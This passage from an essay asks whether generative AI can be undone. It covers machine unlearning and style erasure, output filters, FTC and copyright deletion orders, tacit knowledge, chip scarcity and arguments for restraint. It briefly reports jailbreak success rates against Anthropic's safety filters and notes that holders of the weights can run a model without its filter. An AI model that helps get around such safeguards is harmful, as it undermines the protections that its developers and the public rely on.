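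Repeated removals make the damage worse. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that removed Harry Potter books from Meta's Llama 2 in three rounds. The books share so much that each removal affected the next, and most methods left the model much less useful in general. The paper's own method reduced this decline. A developer who had to honour authors' claims as they arrived would face many more rounds.

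These tests also mostly check whether a model can repeat exact passages, so they don't show whether it has lost the ability to write like a particular novelist. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a model can pass them and still produce material derived from the book, such as fan fiction. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes unlearning research as being at an early stage. Further training can often restore an ability that unlearning has suppressed.

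### Erasing a painter's style

Researchers have measured style removal more directly in image generators. They usually adjust the parts of the model that connect an artist's name with a style, then compare the pictures it makes before and after the change. They most often test this with Van Gogh because his style is easy to recognise.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) introduces CARE, a method that tries to avoid changing what the remaining styles depend on. The table gives damage to other painters' styles as FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, so a lower score means less damage.

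| Style erased | Van Gogh | Picasso | Monet | Warhol | Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | erased | 5.86 | 2.44 | 8.59 | 4.80 |
| Picasso | 5.18 | erased | 1.69 | 7.53 | 4.36 |
| Monet | 5.85 | 5.46 | erased | 7.21 | 4.22 |

These are small changes. When the researchers instead told the unmodified model to avoid Picasso's style at each request, it produced less of his style, but the damage to other styles rose above 90 in several cases.

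Erasing Van Gogh's style changed Warhol's more than three times as much as Monet's, although Monet is closer to Van Gogh in period and manner. Some styles may simply get higher scores on this measure, but the pattern fits *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026), which finds that a style depends on more of the model's components than an object does. The damage from erasing a style is also less concentrated among similar styles, so a developer can't protect the rest of the model with a short list of neighbouring painters. *HOSE* (2026) reports that many methods erase too much and leave washed-out colours or distorted shapes.

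It is also unclear how to tell whether an erasure has worked. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) covers erasing the video-game character Mario and the style of Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI. Erasing Mario worked noticeably less well for prompts that did not name him. According to the paper, a common score, which compares a picture with its prompt, can also rate erasure as less thorough in a picture that has lost the style than in one that still has some of it. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses GPT-5 to judge whether the artist's style is still visible, but McKernan might disagree with GPT-5's judgment or with the score.

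### Filters on a hosted service

A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. The host checks each request, each output or both, and refuses anything that matches a list or that a second model flags. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist but allowed the styles of whole studios. Users promptly made huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, is a living artist.

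Filters use extra compute on every request and refuse some harmless ones. In early 2025, Anthropic published figures for filters aimed at questions about chemical and biological weapons. The filters needed 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. They also cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. A filter for artistic style would probably make more mistakes, because the line between influence and imitation is much less clear.

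A filter blocks access to a model's ability only until the host switches it off, which is as easy as switching it on. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without the filter.

### Models that regulators ordered companies to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete models as well as data since 2019. These are some of the main cases:

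| Year | Company | What it did | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Gathered Facebook users' data deceptively | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Used photos from its storage app to develop face recognition | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data and the resulting models |
| 2022 | WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | Collected children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | The data, and models built with it |
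| 2023 | Ring | Used customers' home videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and models derived from them |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The photos, and models derived from them |

These cases concerned privacy and deception, and none of the models generated stories or pictures. Deletion was practical because only one company held each model. The companies could still start again with data they had obtained properly. By the time of the order, Everalbum had closed its photo app and was selling face recognition under the name Paravision.

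The FTC has been less severe with generative tools. In 2024 it barred a company called Rytr from selling a service that generated customer reviews, then set that order aside in December 2025.

### What copyright law allows a court to destroy

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act gives judges a similar power. They may order the destruction of copies made or used unlawfully, and of plates, moulds, masters and other articles that can reproduce such copies. The Act defines a copy broadly, as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine.

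A rights holder could therefore argue that a model's weights are an unlawful copy, or that they are the modern equivalent of a printing plate. Both arguments require a finding of infringement. If a court decides that training was fair use (the American rule that permits some copying without permission) and that the outputs do not infringe either, it has no copyright basis for ordering the model destroyed. Even after finding infringement, a judge may choose damages or a narrower order instead.

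### Whether the weights contain the works

The small size of a model relative to its training data is evidence that it doesn't store everything it saw. Stable Diffusion 1.5's weights take up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and its developers drew on a collection of more than two billion captioned pictures. That is about one byte per picture, enough to store a single letter.

A model can still store a few works very well, especially those that appear many times in its training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested 50-token passages. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing passages that covered about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. An even chance requires a probability of about 98.6% on average for each correct token, since 0.986^50 is about 0.5. Most of the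 books they tested were memorised far less.

European courts have reached different conclusions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training happened outside the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. It dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts.

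According to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, Getty's remaining argument was that the model's weights were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability AI replied that the weights record statistical relationships and that nobody can turn them back into the originals. On 4 November 2025 the High Court sided with Stability AI. According to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*, it held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal that December, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

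A week after the High Court's judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". When simply asked for a song's words, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them almost exactly. The court concluded that the lyrics were stored in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that storing a work as probability values still counts as copying it. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, GEMA did not have to show where in the model the words were stored.

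OpenAI had relied on a European exception for text and data mining. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the judges limited the exception to temporary analysis and held that it does not cover lasting copies inside a model. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), it argues that models learn statistical patterns and keep no copies that anyone can simply call up.

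The same Munich court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, when GEMA won against Suno, an American company whose models generate songs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard part of the original, but an MP3 file is still a copy of the song. The comparison works well only for works that Suno's model can reproduce closely, and there are many it can't.

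The disagreement comes partly from the evidence. GEMA showed the court recognisable lyrics and melodies, while Getty's output claim was no longer part of the case when the judge considered the weights. The legal tests also differ, which affects the remedy. If only outputs infringe, a developer can comply by blocking them, as Stability AI did. If the weights themselves are a copy, blocking outputs doesn't end the infringement, and the developer needs a licence, successful unlearning or a new model.

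So far the remedies have been much milder than destruction. The ruling against OpenAI awarded damages and prohibited further use of the lyrics. Suno must pay damages, which the court has yet to set, and The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* adds that Suno may not produce close imitations of six songs. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports that Suno said it was considering an appeal.

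### What the American cases have destroyed

The largest settlement so far requires Anthropic to destroy files but not models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over millions of books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books Anthropic had bought, but he declined to extend fair use to the pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works.

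Anthropic must destroy the original files from both pirate libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Courthouse News reported a deadline of 30 days after final judgment. One objector also asked for the deletion of Anthropic's AI models, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on 20 July that this went beyond the scope of the settlement (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). She also noted Anthropic's statement that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

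Authors kept the right to sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed in August. Two came from law firms seeking fees, and the third came from a class member who objected to the payouts, the lawyers' fees and the exclusion of books with unregistered copyrights.

Other American rulings have been mixed. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) describes a June 2025 decision in Meta's favor in which the judge warned that similar copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence, a legal-research company, had no fair-use right to train a search tool on 2,243 summaries by a competitor. The court noted that the tool could not generate new text, so the decision may not carry over to chatbots.

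The news publishers' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft has the most at stake for existing models. *The New York Times* sued in December 2023 and asked the court to destroy every GPT model and training set that incorporated its work. The proceedings now combine 12 lawsuits, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026). OpenAI asked for a ruling on fair use in September 2026, and Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government supported its defense. In early November, publishers with claims over 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On 4 December another appeals court revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which want OpenAI to remove copyrighted material from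 its training sets, according to TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the image service Midjourney. In September a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). Getty never had such a complete record. On 23 November a judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing pictures (Clough, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*, 2026). By early December, none of these American cases had produced an order to destroy a generative model.

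### What an order would achieve

A destruction order could work completely against a hosted model, because the company holds the weights, has lawyers and assets, and can be punished by a judge for disobeying. Users would lose the model at once, much as Sora's users did. But lawsuits move more slowly than product cycles. The *Times* sued nearly three years before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-4o is due to leave the API in January 2027. An order that named only the models in the original complaint would mostly reach ones OpenAI had already retired. To have much effect, it would have to cover later models trained on the same material or on the old models' outputs. This is possible, since several FTC orders cover anything derived even partly from the unlawful data.

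An order to destroy a model would have much less effect if its weights had already been published. An American injunction binds the defendant, its agents and people who knowingly act together with it, so it wouldn't bind a student who had downloaded the file two years earlier. Large websites and cloud companies would probably remove the model to avoid being sued, so businesses would find it harder to use and the developer would stop improving it. People with private copies could keep using it, as users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did after Runway deleted the official file. To stop them, a rights holder would have to find and sue them one by one.

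A developer that is free to retrain would lose time and money but could recover most of the ability. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models with 7 billion weights on it. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The Llama models were already old by 2025, so the experiment doesn't show that openly licensed text is enough for a frontier model. In *CommonCanvas* (2023), Gokaslan and colleagues reported that people rated an image model trained on about 70 million Creative Commons images roughly level with Stable Diffusion 2.

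Companies can also license or buy the training data they lack. When Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026. If Judge Alsup's reasoning is upheld, a developer could buy printed novels, scan them and train on them without a licence. That would make it easier to rebuild models like the fine-tuned ones whose prose expert readers preferred in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study.

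Where the law requires permission to train on people's work, a developer couldn't easily replace the work of those who refuse to license it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which takes neither side in the *Times* case, warns that if training is not fair use, only the largest companies may be able to pay for the data, and many open-source developers would drop out. A ruling meant to restrain companies such as OpenAI could therefore leave them with fewer competitors and reduce the supply of new open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

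## Whether the skills and machines to build such models could be lost

A company that has to destroy a model can train another only if it still has the people, data and chips. The best-known argument that the knowledge behind a technology can be lost concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing bombs for long enough, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented them. Most people assume the opposite, that such knowledge can't be lost once it is out, and they usually cite nuclear weapons as proof.

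### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words, symbols or diagrams, so people can share it and preserve it indefinitely in documents and computer files. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has not been written down and perhaps could not be. People learn it by watching someone who has it and by practising, so it is lost if the last person who has it dies without training a successor. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a gap of about two generations in designing and making nuclear bombs might be enough to lose the tacit knowledge involved. Later engineers would still have the diagrams, but they would have to work out much of the rest again.

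Missing knowledge can be mundane. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves even though the engineers had all the materials they needed. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a machine that spins at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute.

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the evidence about nuclear bombs, which starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and most of the hard problems had turned out to be in engineering.

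MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but said the programs left out a good deal of the physics. They counted a prediction as good if the test came within 25% of it. A new designer took five years to become useful, and the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook but gave up.

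The last part of the evidence is how long later programmes took, even with help:

| Country | Start | First test | What its designers had to work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Published physics |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | The memories of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
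| France | 1955 | 1960 | No earlier design, as far as anyone knows |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some Soviet training and shredded but legible notes |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British changed the design twice and filled gaps in the explosive with sticky tape.

The United States stopped making a warhead material code-named Fogbank around 1989 and needed it again about a decade later. New batches failed for years, until engineers found that the old process had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed and that nobody had known was important.

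### Why the conclusion is qualified

Later teams also knew that a bomb could be built, which the Americans had not known when they started. During the war, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's success in 1952 encouraged France in the same way. Later teams could also concentrate on one design instead of pursuing several in parallel, as the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later teams had these advantages, and that some of the skill survives in related fields such as nuclear power.

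The timings are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. That usually took far more effort than the design, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The American designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on testing. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts an experiment on the question, in which the American government asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but they didn't have to build the bomb, which was the part the Soviet and British teams had struggled with most.

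*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of their article, calls the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". That goes further than the article's evidence. The article's own conclusion, that rebuilding the bomb would be partly like reinventing it, is easier to defend. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, makes a similar argument. He thinks the knowledge may never disappear from the world, but a country could find it terribly hard to relearn after a long break.

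Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, reconsidered the argument in 2007 and proposed a "transactional" view of tacit knowledge, in which what people can leave unsaid depends on who they are dealing with. If he is right, veterans who have to explain their work to newcomers will put into words things they never needed to tell one another, so tacit knowledge is not a fixed stock that shrinks as experts retire.

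### How much of the recipe is public

The know-how for making generative models is far more public than the know-how for making bombs ever was. One measure is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, and published the code for every record. METR (2026) sorted the 77 records by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest a further 1.6 times. These gains multiply, so the first two, which draw on published work, account for a factor of about 20.

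The best-documented case of rebuilding an older model is OpenAI's GPT-2. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has rebuilt it several times with code that anyone can download.

| Date | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI's original) | 32 Google TPU v3 | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 | 12 hours | about $290 |
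| January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | about $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The 2019 and January 2026 figures are Karpathy's, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The others come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, Willison (2025) and RepoPilot, a service that summarises code projects. For October 2025 and March 2026, the cost is the time multiplied by a rental price of $24 an hour.

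The newer models match GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests, but nobody checked whether their stories are as good. The fall in cost also comes partly from newer chips, which would be unavailable if the means to make them were lost. METR's note cites two estimates of the gain since 2019, one of about 75 times in cost and one of about 700 times in speed on the same hardware. The two estimates are closer on the number of calculations needed, which has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that is a 27- to 41-fold reduction, which would last as long as the published methods survived.

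GPT-2 is weak by today's standards. Among strong models, OLMo 3 probably has the most complete public recipe. The Allen Institute for AI released it in November 2025 with its training text, code and intermediate versions. The institute estimated that the largest version, with 32 billion weights, would cost about $2.75 million to train, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 an hour each. The estimate excludes salaries. A university consortium or a medium-sized company could afford that amount, but not the billions of dollars that Second Thoughts gives as the price of a leading model.

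### What the recipe leaves out

METR points out that the contest's record omits failed ideas, and a team starting again would have to find out again which ones fail. Tricks that help a model with 124 million weights may not help one a thousand times larger, though one speedrun idea, a training method called Muon, did carry over to large Chinese models.

Published code can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In the speedrun, the program had ignored one of its settings for months before an AI agent spotted the error. The contest's runs take minutes, so such a mistake wastes little computing time. On a run that occupies thousands of chips for months, engineers have to decide from a few noisy curves whether to stop. Meta's engineers kept a public log while training OPT-175B, a large language model, in 2021 and 2022. Hardware failures alone forced them to restart by hand at least 35 times in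 about two months.

Weapons designers had a similar problem when the United States stopped nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. They came to trust their simulations more, particularly the younger staff, but that trust collapsed when testing resumed and showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing. A large training run is the closest thing AI developers have to a nuclear test. After a decade without one, they would probably be confident in unchecked predictions from small models.

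Some companies have spent billions on a leading model without much success, so money alone doesn't guarantee this skill. But many more people have it than ever knew how to design nuclear weapons, and they change jobs often, as Bill Peebles did when he took his knowledge of Sora to a start-up. The skill would disappear only after a very long halt in many countries at once. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and accepted ideas. For generative models, that system would include university courses and cloud companies.

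Saved models could help people relearn these skills. They can explain most of the published literature and write much of the code, but they can't pass on unwritten knowledge nearly as easily. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to AI computing power, set agents to work on a version of the speedrun. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

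### Lost data and surviving weights

Training data is easier to lose than code. Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures from a list of web addresses compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. LAION withdrew the list in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Anyone rebuilding the original model would have to download the pictures again, and many are no longer at those addresses. Site owners are also blocking the crawlers that collect training data. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues estimated that AI crawlers had been shut out of more than a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used collection of web text, mostly within a year.

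Probably nobody could now recreate Stable Diffusion 1.5 exactly, but nobody needs to, because its weights are on thousands of private disks. A file of weights doesn't age, and its owner can copy it perfectly and confirm with a short calculation that the copy is identical. People who had forgotten how to build a large language model could still use a saved one to write stories, and they could train a smaller model on its output. A stored nuclear warhead is harder to preserve. Its tritium decays, its other materials change, and replacement parts never quite match the originals, so its owners need experts to judge whether it still works.

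The software used to run the model file can stop working as it ages. RepoPilot warns that parts of Karpathy's current code depend so closely on Nvidia's chips that a change of hardware or software version can break them. A competent programmer can fix this, because running a model only requires carrying out a published list of multiplications and additions.

### Five years without new chips

Running a model requires a working chip. The best chips depend on very few firms, including TSMC, the three leading makers of fast memory, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds all the machines that print the finest circuits. A war over Taiwan or a severe earthquake there could cut off the supply of these chips for years.

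Take Stanford HAI's estimate that the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, growing 3.3-fold a year. That would make about 56 million by the end of 2026. Suppose that no more arrive for five years and that a fraction f of the remaining chips fails each year. The number left is then

56 million × (1 − f)^5

The value of f is uncertain. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and blamed 220 of them on faulty processors or their memory. If each of those had been a dead chip, the failure rate would be about 9% a year. Some surely worked again after a repair, but old chips without spare parts may fail more often, so the table covers a wide range. Its last column shows how much training the surviving chips could do compared with the start, assuming that methods also keep improving by 1.65 times a year, the middle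 of METR's range.

| Chips that fail each year | Chips left after five years | Capacity to run today's models | Capacity to train, with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43 million | 77% | 9.5 times |
| 10% | 33 million | 59% | 7.2 times |
| 20% | 18 million | 33% | 4.0 times |
| 30% | 9 million | 17% | 2.1 times |

Even at 20% a year, the world would end up with about as much computing power as it had at the end of 2025. If each of those 18 million chips produced 1,000 tokens a second from a text model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, which is plausible when one chip serves many users together, they would produce almost 200,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth, or well over a hundred short stories. Video needs far more calculation, and businesses would outbid hobbyists for the chips, so free video tools would probably be the first to disappear. People with a small image model on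 their own graphics card could keep using it until the card broke.

Chip failures would disrupt training sooner than the last column suggests. A chip that answers requests can work alone or with a few others, but a large training run needs thousands working in sync, and one failure can stop them all. Meta's run was interrupted about every three hours. With 100,000 chips of the same reliability, interruptions would come about every half hour, and more often as the chips aged. A team repeating the OLMo 3 recipe would need only about a thousand good chips, which it could easily find among 18 million. Making a model much larger than today's might become impractical, although training could be spread over smaller groups of chips with some loss of efficiency.

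The most doubtful assumption is that methods would keep improving. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and they would be competing with everyone else for a shrinking stock of chips. If methods stopped improving, the capacity to train models would fall as fast as the capacity to run them. Either way, growth would be a small fraction of what the present trend in chip supply would bring.

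After five years somebody would have to start making chips again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies most strongly to chipmaking because the factories depend heavily on experienced technicians. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers there, and it planned to send people from Taiwan to train local staff. TSMC had this trouble even though it was copying its own process and still had all its records and staff. If the Taiwanese factories were destroyed and their engineers killed or scattered, Samsung and Intel could still make advanced chips, but restoring the lost capacity might take much longer than five years.

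## Agreeing to stop or slow down

A war or an earthquake could stop chipmaking. People could also choose not to build stronger models, or to stop using the existing ones. According to the premise about competition, they won't, because anyone who stops gives an advantage to those who continue. History supports this premise less than its defenders suggest, but events in 2026 support it considerably.

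### The case that restraint must fail

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that work on machines more intelligent than people would continue even if every government feared them. He thought the competitive advantage of each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", was so compelling that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. He also thought that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine worse than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals.

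Vinge's argument holds only if at least one party able to build the technology gains a lot from it and nobody else can stop that party. Art is the weakest of his examples. A studio that makes films more cheaply has an advantage, but a novelist may gain nothing from a tool that puts readers off the book.

Noah Smith's version, which he published on Noahpinion in November 2026, is about timing. If there is some level of ability at which AI starts to improve itself explosively, slower progress still gets there. Halving the pace, he says, would move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. The arithmetic is

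new date = start + (old date − start) / s

where s is the new pace as a fraction of the old one. His two examples are rough, since the first works if the slowdown starts in 2027 and the second if it starts in 2026. With a start in 2027, the formula gives these dates:

| Pace compared with today | If the old date was 2028 | If the old date was 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2029 | 2037 |
| A quarter | 2031 | 2047 |
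| A tenth | 2037 | 2077 |
| Zero | Never | Never |

Smith's conclusion therefore depends on his assumption that the pace is halved. Holding AI to a tenth of its present pace would push the later date back by 45 years, which few people would call a small delay. The formula also assumes that the slowdown lasts the whole time. Three years at half pace, followed by a return to normal, would delay the 2032 date by only 18 months. And if AI's help has already doubled the pace of research at the leading companies, as METR estimates for Anthropic, halving that pace would only bring it back to its 2025 level.

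The frontier keeps rising at every pace in the table except zero, where it stays level, so none of these dates involves a loss of capability.

### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that restraint is radical, pointing out that people pursue very few of the technologies open to them. Her examples of valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons include nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development can be slow even without restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until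 1939.

She also questions whether AI companies and countries are in the kind of race where stopping is foolish. In her simplest model, two sides each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then always the better choice, as Vinge assumed. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs both sides 10. With a 50% chance of disaster, one side's average results are:

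| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, so an agreement could last without anyone enforcing it.

The result depends on the chance of disaster, p. With Grace's payoffs, a side that builds alone gets 9 − 20p on average, which is negative when p is above 45%. Below that level, each side builds regardless of what the other does, and above 90% neither builds. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages don't apply to real AI. But the model shows why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether restraint can last. An AI that only writes better stories has a p close to zero, so fear of catastrophe gives its developer no reason to stop.

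AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three detailed case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that cost, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Safety rules have raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. Companies declined to test covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, although this might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner.

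Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in all three cases. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Lack of use then slowed development. Nuclear plants, for example, stayed uncompetitive because builders had few chances to learn how to make them cheaper.

But norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts says the main weakness in its evidence is that the benefits of defying the norms mostly went to the public, so no company or official had much to gain. The makers of generative models sell subscriptions, so they can collect much more of the value themselves.

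Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled the largest collection of cases. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that states delayed or abandoned even though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis. That analysis should shorten the list, because some technologies fail without anyone holding them back. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor.

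### Cloned people, supersonic airliners and spinning machines

The details of a few cases are more useful than a long list, which can't settle whether AI is similar. The most useful details are who wanted the technology, how easily others could spot a breach, and what it took to make a copy.

In 1997, Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. Many countries soon banned cloning to produce a baby, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human is probably biologically feasible, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, and few people want one. A clinic could hide a breach for years, but it would need skilled embryologists, many donated eggs and many women willing to carry pregnancies that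 would mostly fail. Grace notes that countries held back without an explicit agreement, even where genetic manipulation might have made them more competitive. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, which is technically easier than cloning, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Supersonic airliners come closer to a real reversal. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and from the 1970s until 2003 it carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. No airline has offered supersonic flights since, so the trip now takes about twice as long. Congress stopped paying for an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. The ban lasted more than 50 years before President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. Anyone who broke it would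 have been heard for miles, and building another supersonic airliner would have taken billions of dollars and a whole aircraft industry. Ethics or caution was only part of the reason supersonic travel ended. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned a great deal of fuel, so few airlines wanted it at any price.

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried and failed to keep its textile machinery at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and was soon running spinning machines in Rhode Island. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that such bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of industrial technology, and warns that anything offering large economic gains is hard to restrict. But Britain was trying to keep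 an advantage that every rival wanted, so the case is a better guide to export controls than to a joint agreement to stop, in which rivals would share the restraint.

| Technology | Who wanted it | How visible a breach was | What a copy took |
|---|---|---|---|
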